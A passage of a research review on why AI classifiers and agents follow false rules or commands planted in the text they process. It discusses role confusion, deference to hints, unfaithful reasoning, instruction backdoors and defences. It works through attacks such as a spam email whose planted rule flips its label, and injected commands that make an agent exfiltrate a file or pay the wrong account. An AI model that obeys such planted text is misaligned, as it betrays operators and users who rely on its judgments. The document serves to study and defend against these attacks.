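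The bare rule has neither the claim of authority nor the fake reasoning. Its ASR on emails differs by 47 points from that of the version without a conclusion, and the claim, the reported check and the request to reason could each account for some of the difference. Liu and colleagues credit the fake reasoning. The results with random criteria partly support them, because those texts kept the claim of authority and still did worse, by as much as 36 points for Qwen3-4B on reviews. If only authority mattered, the choice of criteria would have made no difference. We don't know how much each part contributes to the remaining effect.

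A cleaner ablation would test all four combinations of the two main ingredients, with the claim of authority and the reported check each present or absent. *Decision Hijacking* (2026), another study of attacks on Jev, used a tightly controlled comparison that changed only the style of an injected command, left every other byte of the input alone, and called the model five times per version. Adding a phrase about ignoring earlier instructions made the attack less effective on average, but most cases hardly changed, so a looser comparison could easily have missed the effect.

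### Controls for a sound test

The control text should match the rule in length, position and formatting. A rule of 55 tokens needs a control of 55 tokens, written in ordinary prose that could plausibly appear in an email, because mock Latin is itself a sign of spam. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that standard training data let probes, small classifiers meant to detect injected text, use position and formatting as shortcuts. The researchers therefore gave each formatted attack a twin with the same position and surrounding material but no injection. It would also be wise to use more than one control text, because any single one could happen to change the answer itself. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) found that prompts with no relevance to a task can steer models of up to 27 billion parameters, though those prompts came from a deliberate search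 and an arbitrary paragraph will seldom have as much influence.

Injecting a true rule tests whether the rule's content matters. For the lottery email, a true rule might be that a stranger's request for bank details is a sign of spam. A model that applies this rule should still label the email as spam. If true rules produce as many wrong labels as false ones, the model is reacting to the presence of a rule rather than to its content.

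An irrelevant rule has the same official tone as the false rule but no bearing on the label. For example, it might state that emails with attachments belong in a particular folder. If adding it changes a label, the cause is the tone or the oddity of finding a filing policy in an email. For spam, this is a better baseline than mock Latin because it too is an official-sounding rule, which is the most suspicious thing about the false rule.

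The same false rule should also go into the trusted instruction, where the model is right to follow it, to show how well the model can apply the rule at all. Suppose the bare rule changed 95% of the labels when the operator gave it and 45% when the sender did. The model would then be giving the sender's rule much less weight than the operator's, though still too much. If the rates were 50% and 45%, the model would hardly distinguish the sender from the operator, and the modest ASR would only mean that the rule was hard for it to apply. The bare rule's 45.5% on emails is consistent with either explanation, because the experiment has no such comparison.

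The last control is to repeat the same query, because models often choose their words partly at random and can give the same input different labels. When Wang and colleagues repeated a query to Jev with no added text, 1.4% of its correct decisions changed, all in one of the three datasets, where the rate was 4.4%. They also repeated their 75 successful attacks, which used comments that add no facts. They ran each one five more times, and 72 succeeded every time. Noise of this size could not produce an ASR of 96%, but it is about as large as the effect of removing the verdict.

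Repeated runs would also allow a proper paired comparison, which Wang and colleagues used for their ablations. This test leaves out the emails for which both texts change the answer or neither does, and checks whether the rule changed the answer for more of the remaining emails than the control did. Liu and colleagues have released their data and code, so another group could run this comparison on the same emails, separately for spam and legitimate mail.

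## Why does a model accept a rule found inside the text it is judging?

Gemma's published explanations apply the sender's criteria to the item, but they don't show why it accepted those criteria. Gemma may base its label on whatever criteria are available. It may mistake the sender's words for the operator's, or for its own reasoning. It may defer to a suggested answer, as models often do. Or it may copy the rule into its reasoning and then rely on the copy. Researchers have tested most of these possibilities on agents, exam-style questions or arithmetic, but hardly at all on comments, reviews and emails.

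### Building a label on stated criteria

Liu and colleagues suggest that models accept an injected rule because it looks just like the criteria they tend to write down before choosing a label. A model may therefore use the rule as a step in its own reasoning instead of checking it as a claim in an email. They base this account on earlier research into written explanations, and none of their experiments tests it directly.

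The lottery email shows how this could work, token by token. Suppose a model reasons before it answers and has just written "An email is spam if it". Without the rule, a likely next token is "asks", followed by "for money or personal data". The model then checks the email for such a request and finds the bank details and the passport, which makes "spam" by far the most likely label.

Now the email also contains the rule about links. The model predicts each token from earlier ones, including those in the rule, through a mechanism called attention. After "An email is spam if it", the token "contains" becomes more likely than "asks", and after "contains" the most likely words are "a link". The model therefore checks for links in its next sentence and correctly writes that there are none. Its own text now states that spam contains a link and that this email doesn't, so the label that fits is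 "legitimate". The only bad choice was the token "contains", because everything after it was a sensible continuation.

The same point can be put as a formula. If *c* stands for the criterion that the model writes, then

*P*(spam) = Σ *P*(*c*) × *P*(spam | *c*)

where the sum runs over the criteria it might write. To take invented numbers, suppose the model answers "spam" 98% of the time after writing the criterion about personal data, and 5% of the time after writing the one about links. If it chooses the link criterion only 2% of the time, the probability of "spam" is

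0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.96

If the injected rule raises that 2% to 80%, the probability becomes

0.20 × 0.98 + 0.80 × 0.05 ≈ 0.24

The model applies each criterion exactly as well as before, but it usually picks the wrong one.

This explanation is incomplete, because models don't always reason before they answer. In the examples that Liu and colleagues published, Gemma gives the wrong label before its reasons, so those reasons can't have caused the label. The cause must have been in the input, which already contained the rule and the fake reasoning. The fake reasoning may have replaced the steps that Gemma hadn't written, which would explain why the rule worked so much better with it. Gemma's own reasons might then be an after-the-fact justification, even though they match the rule.

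If labels depend on the criteria, a rule should fail when the item meets its criterion. The attack success rate (ASR) was lower with random criteria, which fits this prediction, especially for Qwen3-4B on reviews. A rule should also have some effect without fake reasoning. The rule alone changed 61.6% of Qwen3-4B's correct labels on comments, 59.2% on emails and 35.3% on reviews, although this model had no filler control.

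A more direct test would vary whether the model writes its reasons before or after the label. Liu and colleagues came close with a side task that required a machine-readable format with the reason first, but they published only how often Gemma followed that format under attack, not the attack success rate.

### Mistaking who is speaking

Chat systems mark each part of the input with a role, usually system (the operator's standing instructions), user, tool (web pages and other retrieved data), the model's own reasoning, or its replies. Developers intend these markers to show how much authority each part has. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer the role mostly from how the text sounds, and that text which imitates a role gains that role's authority. They call this *role confusion*. On this account, a classifier follows an injected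 rule because it mistakes the rule for the operator's policy, or mistakes fake reasoning in the text for its own.

To measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text, Ye and colleagues trained *role probes*. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally for each token. In ordinary conversations, a user's message has a user marker and also sounds like a user, so a probe could learn either cue. To rule out the second, the researchers took 1,250 passages of web text per model and wrapped each passage in all five role markers in turn. The words were the same in every version, so the probe could learn only the effect of the marker. For a token *t* with activations *h*ₜ, it returns five probabilities that add up to 1. One of them is

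Userness(*t*) = *P*(user | *h*ₜ)

and the other roles have similar scores.

Ye and colleagues then applied the probes to text whose style and marker disagree. In a short conversation about gardening, passages of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning scored an average of 85% for the reasoning role with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% with the whole conversation marked as user text. The researchers also marked users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. Average Userness stayed between 76% and 88% in all four models.

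Userness also predicted which attacks on an agent succeeded. The agent had to summarise web pages that contained a command to send a private file to an outsider. The command was always the same, but there were 212 versions of the text around it, some of which claimed that the user had written the command. Over 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. The Userness scores covered only the command and came from activations computed before the agent wrote anything.

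Role confusion could explain why Qwen3-4B mostly ignored plain commands but followed false rules. Ye and colleagues argue that models that resist injected commands do so by recognising familiar attacks rather than by tracking who wrote what. A rule about what counts as spam doesn't resemble a familiar attack, so recognising attacks wouldn't help a model resist it.

Fake reasoning also made injected commands more effective in their tests on agents. A plain command in a web page succeeded 0% to 2% of the time, except on GPT-OSS-20B, where it succeeded 26% of the time. Adding fake reasoning that justified obeying the command raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% on every model. This resembles the gap between the bare rule and the full text in the classification experiment. But the fake reasoning added an argument for obeying as well as a change in style, so we can't conclude from this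 comparison that the models took it for their own thoughts.

The main weakness of the probe evidence is that a model may not use what a probe can read. The 212 versions of the surrounding text also differed in other ways, and a claim that the user wrote the command might raise both Userness and obedience without one causing the other. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) tested for a causal link by changing the activations directly. On GPT-OSS-20B, shifting the activations for retrieved text along the axis between the tool and user roles changed how often the agent followed injected instructions. On a version of Qwen3-30B, a shift of matched size along that axis had no effect, but shifting the activations along a different direction, fitted to whether the model followed the instruction, did.

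The probe readings also differed between the two models. On GPT-OSS-20B, successful attacks had higher Userness than failed ones at all 12 layers that Russinovich examined, while on Qwen3-30B Userness didn't predict success. Yet GPT-OSS-20B was one of the more resistant classifiers on comments and emails in the Singapore experiment. The two experiments used very different texts, but a model's tendency to confuse roles evidently doesn't determine how vulnerable it is to false rules.

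In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (October 2026), Gupta and Tembey found weaker results with two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. For each model, they used a role probe to score how much the text in 2,000 prompts with an injection and 1,000 harmless ones resembled the system role inside the model. The probe's AUROC, the probability that a random injected prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, was 0.707 on Qwen and 0.770 on Gemma. Chance gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

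If role confusion causes attacks to succeed, successful attacks should stand out more than failed ones. On Qwen they did, with an AUROC of 0.822 for successful attacks and 0.631 for failed ones. On Gemma the figures were 0.802 and 0.757, a difference that is probably real but small. The later results suggest that the strength of the relationship between role confusion and attack success depends on the model. They don't refute the earlier ones, because Ye and colleagues measured the user role and Gupta and Tembey measured the system role.

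Models also sometimes notice an injection and still don't defend against it. Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Dong and colleagues of 634 steps at which a probe detected that Qwen3-8B, working as an agent, had read an injection. In 47.0% of those steps, the model recognised the risk in writing but took no defensive action. That isn't the same as obeying the injection, but a mistake about who wrote the text is unlikely to explain these cases.

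Nobody seems to have applied role probes to toxicity, review or spam classifiers. The prompts in the Singapore experiment appear to have put the operator's task and the email in a single message. If so, both had the same role marker, and the model had only headings and dashes to tell them apart. Removing the verdict and the markers that imitate the model's own thoughts made little difference to Gemma on emails, which fits the claim that markers matter little. But the remaining text still read like a model reasoning, so this result doesn't show whether style matters. Testing that would require rewriting the same rule and check in neutral prose.

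### Deferring to a hint

Models also follow suggested answers that come without any rule. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that irrelevant features of a prompt, such as the order of the options in a multiple-choice question, could affect both a model's answer and its reasoning. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (Wang, Alazali and Zhong, 2026) gives the example of a prompt which mentions that a famous professor thinks the answer is C. The model picks C whether or not it is right, then writes an explanation for C that doesn't mention the professor. Researchers call such an explanation *unfaithful* because it doesn't give the real cause of the answer.

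Liu and colleagues suggest that false rules exploit the same tendency to agree. Agreement with the suggested label doesn't fully explain the effect, because random criteria with the same verdict did clearly worse on comments and reviews. The bare rule also states no conclusion about the particular item, so a model can't simply copy one from it.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, still follow hints and don't always admit it. Chen and colleagues reported this for commercial models in 2025, and *Lie to Me* (2026) found it in models that anyone can download. In the 2026 study, models acknowledged hints that looked like grading rules in 77.7% of cases, among the highest rates for any type of hint, and hints that looked like metadata in 69.9%. The researchers had expected models to be least open about these two types. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness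 of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that openness also depends on where and how a cue reaches the model.

Gemma's published explanations cite the injected criteria, so by this standard they are more faithful than the explanation that left out the professor. If other classifiers' explanations mentioned false rules as often as these models' explanations mentioned rule-like hints, an operator who read every explanation would still miss between a fifth and a third of the cases.

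Whether a model's answer depends on its written steps at all is partly a matter of training. Wang and colleagues studied this by training very small models from scratch on two million calculations in three parts, such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic is modulo 97, so −1 becomes 96. After training, the researchers replaced the first number in the middle part with a random one. If the 18 becomes 30, a model that relies on the middle part outputs 11, while a model that skips it still outputs 96.

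The models relied on the middle part as long as it contained few errors in the training data. They learned to skip it once its errors passed a threshold, which depended on how many errors the starting expressions contained. With errors in 1% of the starting expressions and 10% of the middle parts, a model relied on the middle part early in training, later became very uncertain whenever it disagreed with the starting expression, and eventually ignored it.

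These models have three layers and can only do arithmetic, so we can learn little about a spam filter from their thresholds. But they illustrate a general problem. A false middle step misleads the model that reasons faithfully, while the model that skips the step still gets the right answer. Making a classifier's label depend more closely on its written reasoning would make its explanations more faithful, but it could also make a false rule in that reasoning more likely to change the label.

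Wang and colleagues also claim that shortcuts make models skip steps more often. They used calculations of the form

(*a* − *b*) × *c* → *d* × *c* → *o*

modulo 38, and counted *c* = 0, 2 or 19 as shortcuts because these values make the result easier to guess. As their measure of skipping, they took the share of cases in which a random change to *d* leaves the model's answer the same. This measure doesn't work for shortcuts. If *c* is 0, the result is 0 for every *d*, so even a model that never skips a step keeps its answer. In general, such a model keeps its answer with probability gcd(*c*, 38)/38, where gcd is the greatest common divisor. The average for the three shortcut values is

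(1 + 1/19 + 1/2) / 3 ≈ 0.52

compared with about 0.08 over all values of *c*. A higher share on the shortcut calculations would therefore prove nothing. The paper's text actually reports a lower share on them, which by its own definition would mean less skipping. So the experiment is useful evidence about errors in training data, but it doesn't establish when a shortcut replaces step-by-step reasoning.

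### Quoting a value, then adopting it

A model that does rely on its written reasoning can be misled if the injected text gets into that reasoning. Russinovich found this in September 2026 while studying why his defence for agents failed against one kind of attack. Like reasoning hijacking, that attack leaves the task in place but changes something within it. The agent does what the user asked but uses a value the attacker supplied, for example by paying the right bill into the wrong account.

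The agent first quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning and later used the value as its own. Half of the time, the value appeared more than about 1,300 characters into the output. In the lottery example, a classifier might write that, according to the email, only messages with links are spam, then check for links a few sentences later without mentioning where that criterion came from.

Russinovich trained linear probes to predict whether the agent would adopt the value. Probes on activations from the injected text, or from later parts of the prompt, did no better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.447 to 0.527. Probes on activations from the point where the agent wrote the value reached 0.824 to 0.903. This suggests that adoption is determined while the agent writes its output, rather than while it reads the prompt.

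Failing to find an earlier trace is weaker evidence than finding one at the later point, because a different probe might have succeeded. Gupta and Tembey describe another 2026 study, *BASIS*, in which attention-based probes predicted, before the model produced its first word, whether an attack would succeed, with a mean AUROC of 0.953 across six models and four tasks. *BASIS* may have tested a different kind of attack, so both findings could be right. But the first study alone doesn't show that the outcome can never be predicted from a model's activations.

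Russinovich's defence also provides some evidence that injected text can influence a model in more than one way. The defence subtracts the direction associated with following injected instructions from the model's representation of all retrieved text. With it, attacks that claimed authority succeeded 65% to 79% less often, but a bare instruction succeeded only 34% less often. A bare instruction can apparently influence an agent without first looking like an order from someone in charge.

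It is uncertain how far this carries over to classifiers, because a classifier has to apply a rule to an item, whereas an agent can copy a value unchanged. A model also has to write some text to quote and adopt a rule, so this can't explain a wrong label at the start of an answer, as in Gemma's published examples. It is a more plausible explanation for models like GPT-OSS-20B, which normally reason before they answer.

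### Which explanations compete?

Some of these explanations fit together. Quoting and adopting is one way a rule in the email can become one of the criteria the model uses to choose its label. Role confusion could add to the effect by leading the model to give the rule more weight than a sender's opinion deserves.

Role confusion and deference are harder to reconcile, at least as explanations of the same wrong label, because in role confusion the model misidentifies the source of the rule, while in deference it may identify the source correctly and follow the rule anyway. Basing a label on written criteria also conflicts with justifying it afterwards, since criteria that the model writes only to defend a label have no influence on it.

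The table gives rough predictions for three changes to the classification experiment, assuming in each row that only one explanation is at work.

| Explanation | The text openly presents the rule as the sender's opinion | The model must give its label before any reasons | The item meets the criterion, but the text claims otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label built on stated criteria | Little change | Weaker effect, unless fake reasoning supplies the steps | Much weaker effect |
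| Role confusion | Much weaker effect | Little change | Little change |
| Deference to a hint | Somewhat weaker effect | Little change | Little change |
| Quoting, then adopting | Little change | No effect | Depends on whether the model checks |

Liu and colleagues tested something like the last of these changes when they used random criteria. The clear drops on comments and reviews favour the account based on stated criteria, while the small drop for Gemma on emails fits role confusion or deference better. Theirs is also the only one of these studies to use toxicity, review and spam tasks. It mostly shows which texts change a label, not what happens inside the model. In the one internal measurement, attention moved away from the operator's instruction when the rule was present, which is consistent with all four explanations.

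For classifiers, the account based on stated criteria currently has the best support, because only it clearly predicts that the rule's content should matter. It probably isn't sufficient, because Gemma accepted many false reports about what an item contained. A model that merely chose the wrong criterion and then applied it carefully would have rejected them.

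## Which supplied rules do models follow, and which do they ignore?

Models often accept criteria from the operator's instruction, worked examples or a written definition of the label, as we would expect if they base their labels on whatever criteria are available. But they may ignore an operator's definition if it is unusual, even though a rule in a stranger's email can change the label. Experiments on rules that don't come from the sender help to separate the effect of a rule's features from the effect of its source.

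### Rules in the operator's instruction

The simplest kind of rule lets a single cue decide the label. For example, a rule might label any text containing a certain meaningless word as positive, whatever else it contains. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, put rules like this into the operator's instruction. The attacker in their scenario is a dishonest seller of customised chatbots, whose customers can't see the instruction. Applying the rule isn't an error by the model, because it can't distinguish this rule from an honest operator's.

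The six models are now old: LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku. They classified sentences from film reviews, text messages (spam or legitimate), news articles, encyclopaedia entries and product reviews. The cue was a meaningless word, a sentence structure (an opening clause starting with a word like "when" or "if") or the topic of the text. The topic rules were used when the task was to judge sentiment, and they gave every text on one topic the same sentiment. For these rules, the prompt also made the model write down the topic before judging the sentiment.

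Zhang and colleagues' attack success rate (ASR) differs from the one that Liu and colleagues use. It is the share of all texts with the cue that get the label named in the rule, including texts for which that label is correct. With two equally common labels, a rule that does nothing therefore scores 50%. If the classifier is otherwise accurate, and the rule changes a share φ of the texts that belong under the other label, then

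rate = ½ + ½ × φ

so a rate of 90% means that the rule changed 80% of the labels it could change.

On text messages, the word rule reached 100% for every model and both labels. The encyclopaedia entries were harder. The table shows their rates in per cent, averaged over four target categories for the word and structure rules, and over four topics and both sentiments for the topic rule.

| Model | Meaningless word | Sentence structure | Topic |
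| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-7B | 74 | 47 | 98 |
| Mistral-7B | 68 | 69 | 97 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 87 | 69 | 97 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 78 | 99 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 89 | 99 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 99 | 96 | 97 |
| Chance | 7 | 7 | 50 |

The three commercial models followed the word rule almost without exception. Five of the six models did worse when the cue was a sentence structure. The program that rewrote the texts to give them that structure may have failed on some, but Claude scored 96% on the same texts, so such failures can explain little of the drop. The models followed the topic rule very well, even after allowing for its higher chance level. A language model can easily tell that a text is about a village, even though this rule looks like the most complicated of the three to a person. The model had also already written down the topic, as the prompt required.

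GPT-4 often ignored one topic rule, which gave every legitimate text message the same sentiment. It followed this rule only 58.5% of the time for one sentiment and 69.0% for the other, hardly more than chance, but followed the equivalent rule about spam messages 96% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't recognise the legitimate messages. That can't be the whole explanation for GPT-4, which sorted spam from legitimate messages with 97.3% accuracy when given that task. Perhaps legitimate messages have too little in common to form a clear topic.

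Zhang and colleagues conclude that more powerful models may be more susceptible, but "more obedient" would be fairer, since a good model should follow the operator's instruction. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 45.5% that Liu and colleagues measured for the bare rule in emails, because the models, rules and measures all differ. For example, the rule about the meaningless word makes one cue sufficient for a label, whereas Liu and colleagues' rules make certain features necessary for it. The rates therefore don't establish that models are about twice as likely to follow a rule from the operator as one from an email's sender. Only a test of the same rule in both the operator's instruction and the email could show whether the source makes a difference.

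A customer who suspects a hidden rule still wants the correct label. In *SLIP*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested ways to get it without seeing the instruction, using GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered the average attack success rate only from 90.2% to 85.0%, and on film sentences the word rule still worked at least 99.75% of the time. This isn't surprising, because a model that reasons carefully from its instruction will also apply the rule in it.

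Their own method has the model extract the phrases that matter for the task and score each from 0 to 100, rather than judge the text in one go. Each label covers part of the scale. The method then drops scores far from the average and converts the mean of the rest into a label. If a happy review's own phrases score 80, 85 and 90 and the meaningless word scores 5, the method drops the 5. With only one genuine phrase, the two scores would be equally far from their average, and the method couldn't tell which to drop.

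The method reduced the average attack success rate to 25.1% when the prompt included worked examples of it. A lower rate doesn't always mean a correct label, because with several categories the model may avoid the label the injected rule calls for and choose another wrong one. On the film sentences, which have only two labels, the method recovered at most 43% to 76% of the correct labels under word and structure rules. It stopped most of the models' rule-following, but a customer still couldn't rely on the labels.

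### Cues in worked examples

An operator can also convey a rule by giving examples that follow it instead of stating it. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* had already shown that models pick up cues from examples, but these cues seem to influence models much less than stated rules do. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on film sentences. In one version, the instruction stated the word rule. In the other, the instruction did not contain the rule, but two of the four worked examples contained the meaningless word and were labeled "negative".

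When the rule was stated, the attack success rate was 89.5% to 100%. When the rule was only shown through two examples, the rate was 39.5% to 53.0%, which is about chance. The models, the cue and the sentences were the same, so the difference came from how the rule was supplied. Two examples may be too few for a model to notice the pattern, and the comparison used only one dataset.

Adding examples to a stated rule sometimes made models follow it less often. For product reviews, Zhang and colleagues gave eight worked examples along with the word rule, then changed two of them to follow it. They expected this to strengthen the rule, but the attack success rate fell from 97.1% to 27.9% on Mistral-7B and from 99.2% to 47.8% on GPT-3.5, with similar drops on LLaMA2-7B and a smaller one on Mixtral. GPT-4 and Claude didn't show this drop. Zhang and colleagues don't explain it, but perhaps labelling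 a review of some other product as pet supplies makes the meaning of the labels less clear to the weaker models.

Planted examples seem to work better when they include reasoning, much as fake reasoning helped the injected rules. Wu and colleagues also tested BadChain, an earlier attack in which the written reasoning contains a planted extra step. Without a defence, it succeeded on film sentences 79.5% of the time on GPT-3.5, 86.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 65.8% on Claude 3. Zhang and colleagues used a different cue and measure, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. *Critical-CoT* (2026) proposes a defence against planted steps in which a second model looks for steps that the problem doesn't need, then ignores the examples and solves the question from scratch.

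More demanding examples reverse the labels, so that every positive review is labelled "negative" and vice versa. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested this on eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and eight tasks, including film reviews and hate speech. He concludes that such models cannot override the ordinary meaning of a label, because their "semantic override rate" was exactly zero.

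That rate is zero by definition, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed label, and no answer can do both. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites the zero as the closest result to its own.

With eight reversed examples, LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy on IMDb reviews fell from 92.4% to 48.4%, so it gave the reversed label in the other 51.6% of its answers. A model that had fully learned the reversal would have scored near zero, and one that ignored it would have stayed near 92%. On hate speech, accuracy fell from 66.4% to 53.7%, so on both tasks the model did about as well as random guessing.

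More reversed examples might have had a larger effect, since one lowered scores on sentiment tasks by only 5 to 10 points, while eight lowered them by more than 40. Krishna Kumar also cites a 2023 experiment by Wei and colleagues in which much larger models learned to reverse their labels. Small models seem able to learn a reversal but resist it, and this resistance probably weakens with size.

### Definitions against names

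Political scientists classify texts with codebooks, documents that define each category and explain how to apply it. A codebook may define a protest more narrowly than people do in everyday use. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) turned three codebooks, on protest events, political violence and party manifestos, into tests for models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. They check whether a model can handle the codebook at all before they measure its accuracy. This order is sensible because a model could reach a respectable accuracy by applying its own idea of a protest instead of the codebook's definition.

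Sun and colleagues studied typed decision models such as Jev, which choose between options supplied by the caller. Each option has a short name and a definition, and the researchers made the two conflict. In one task, "yes" originally meant that a person should inspect a piece of work, and "no" meant that nobody needed to. The researchers swapped the definitions, so that "no" meant a person should inspect it. A model that follows the definitions would switch the name it returns, keeping its decision about inspection the same.

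On 1,200 questions about invoices, software agents, security alerts and customer service, the swap changed 76.9% of the decisions of Laya, an open model that works like Jev. When the names were 0 and 1 instead of "no" and "yes", the same swap changed only 6.5%, so Laya can use the definitions but doesn't use them much when a familiar name suggests something else. With "no" and "yes", the swap also reversed Laya's ranking of the questions. The AUROC fell from 0.938 to 0.232, well below chance, so changing the threshold could not repair the result.

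Jev changed 32.5% of its decisions with the names "yes" and "no", against 2.1% with 0 and 1. Pairs of random strings did about as little harm as numbers, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of "yes" and "no" was responsible. A third model, Open-Jev, fits this explanation less well. It changed 19.5% of its decisions with "yes" and "no" and 3.6% with 0 and 1, but 26.0% with A and B, which should be as neutral as numbers.

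*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, October 2026) used a simpler test, deleting the definitions. On three standard language tasks, one version of Laya was 84.9% accurate with names and definitions, and 85.6% accurate with names alone. The definitions did contain useful information, since the model was 79.7% accurate when neutral letters replaced the names. When each name was paired with the definition of a different option, accuracy fell to 13.6%.

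In those tasks, a model can infer the answer from a name like "positive" alone. Azizi and colleagues built PolicyBench, a set of made-up support tickets in which only the definition contains the rule. A rule might be to escalate a ticket if the customer has a certain plan and wants a refund. The same version of Laya got 89.3% right with the options named A and B, but 74.2% with the names "escalate" and "hold". With those two names swapped, it got 83.6%, better than with the correct names. The names interfered, but this model wasn't simply choosing whichever name sounded right.

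The cause was a single expression in Laya's code, which puts each option's name in front of its definition in the model's input. VON, another open model, receives only the definitions. Without changing either model's parameters, the researchers removed the names from Laya's input and added them to VON's. Renaming the options then had no effect on Laya, and its accuracy in the conflict test rose from 13.6% to 80.7%. VON's accuracy in that test fell from 85.1% to 22.8%.

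Azizi and colleagues present this as evidence against Sun and colleagues, who they say attributed the effect to the restricted output of typed models. But Sun and colleagues mainly suggest that the way a model scores its options might explain why the effect was larger in Laya than in Open-Jev. The new experiment is still valuable because it shows the effect in ordinary language models too. On PolicyBench, neutral letters raised accuracy by 12 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 15 for Mistral-7B.

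The toxicity prompt in *Reasoning Hijacking* includes a definition, but good accuracy doesn't show whether the model used that definition or its own idea of toxicity. Deleting the definition and running the comments again would show how much it contributes. If it contributes little, a sender's criterion is displacing the model's own habits more than the operator's definition. An operator could rename the labels to A and B to give the definition more weight, but the classifier might then also depend more on any other criterion in its input, including a false one.

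Typed models also ignored negation in the question. On seven yes/no tasks, Azizi and colleagues negated the question and reversed the correct answer to match. Every model's accuracy fell about as far below chance as it had been above it, as if the negation weren't there. Negated rules may therefore be harder for models to follow than positive ones, though this experiment tested only negated questions.

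### Constraints that nobody states

Models can also ignore a constraint that they should infer. In February 2026, people on social media shared a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most models chose walking, although the car has to be there. In a follow-up test of 53 models by the company Opper AI, only five answered correctly every time. The short distance is a strong cue for walking, and the question doesn't mention the need to bring the car.

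Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres on seven open models. They measured *s*(*d*), the logarithm of the odds that a model prefers walking at distance *d*, and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop. If the models treated the constraint as decisive, they would choose driving at every distance. Instead, the two curves had much the same shape:

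*s*(*d*) for the car wash ≈ *s*(*d*) for coffee + δ

where δ is a roughly constant shift towards driving, of between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's preference for walking is +8 at 50 metres and +2 at three kilometres, and that the constraint shifts it by −5. At 50 metres the total is +3, so the model recommends walking with a probability of 95%. At three kilometres the total is −3, and the probability is 5%. The constraint has the same influence in both cases, but at 50 metres it is too weak to change the answer.

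A model could treat an injected rule the same way, weighing it alongside the operator's criteria rather than replacing them. In that case, the rule about links should get a borderline advertisement past the filter more easily than the lottery email, where the other evidence of spam is much stronger. If the model applied the rule strictly, both emails should pass because neither contains a link. Liu and colleagues didn't publish separate rates for emails with weaker and stronger evidence of spam, so we can't tell from their published rates which of these happens.

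A correct answer about the car wash doesn't prove that the model thought about the car, either. It may just prefer to drive. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a tiny edit. Moving a couch, for example, requires a vehicle, but moving a lamp doesn't. Their measure is

selectivity = *p*(constraint applies) − *p*(constraint removed)

where *p* is the probability of choosing the action that the constraint would require. Human raters scored 0.87. Claude Opus 4.6 chose that action every time it was necessary, but also 18% of the time when it wasn't, for a score of 0.82. GPT-5.4 had rates of 92% and 31%, for a score of 0.61. All ten models, in versions available in July 2026, made more errors by applying an absent constraint than by missing a real one. The exception was constraints of the car-wash kind, where something has to be at the destination. The models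 still missed 27% of these.

Adding a clause that states the constraint helped models that tended to miss it, by up to 16 points, while an irrelevant clause of the same length made almost no difference. So models follow a stated constraint more reliably than one they have to infer. But they can also apply constraints too readily. DeepSeek R1 had a selectivity of 0.84 until the researchers told it to imagine that the most important resource or place in the question was unavailable. It then applied absent constraints 31 points more often.

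The most relevant result for classifiers comes from a check on the grading, in which Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark answers using instructions that mentioned the constraint, even for questions from which they had removed it. The model marked 95 of 96 correct answers to those questions as wrong. With neutral instructions, it graded all 480 answers in the test correctly. A recent, capable model therefore applied a rule from a trusted source to cases where the rule was false, although the question contained the evidence. The instructions also specified which answer to count as the tempting mistake, which comes close to giving the verdict, so the constraint alone might have caused fewer errors.

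### What makes a rule effective?

These experiments suggest five features that could determine whether a model follows a rule. Researchers have tested most of them on rules from operators, but hardly any on rules from the author of the text being judged.

| Feature of the rule | Evidence from other routes | Rules injected into the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | Word rules beat structure rules on most models, but they are also easier to check | One criterion worked as well as two |
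| Easy to check | The same comparison, with the same problem | Conjecture |
| Fits the ordinary meaning of the label | Tested by swapping and renaming options | Conjecture |
| Position in the prompt | Tested within the operator's instruction | Conjecture |
| Comes with a worked check | Planted reasoning seems to help, bare examples don't | Tested, but together with other changes |

Simplicity and ease of checking are hard to separate. A meaningless word is both a simple cue and easy to find, so the rates for the word rule can't show which property matters. Comparing two other rules could help. A rule that only email from strangers is spam has one condition, but the text of an email may not reveal whether the sender is a stranger. A rule that requires a link, a number and an exclamation mark has three conditions, all easy to check. If ease of checking is what matters, the second rule should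 change more labels. Fake reasoning would spoil this test because it gives the model the result of the check. That may be why dropping one of two criteria made so little difference in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

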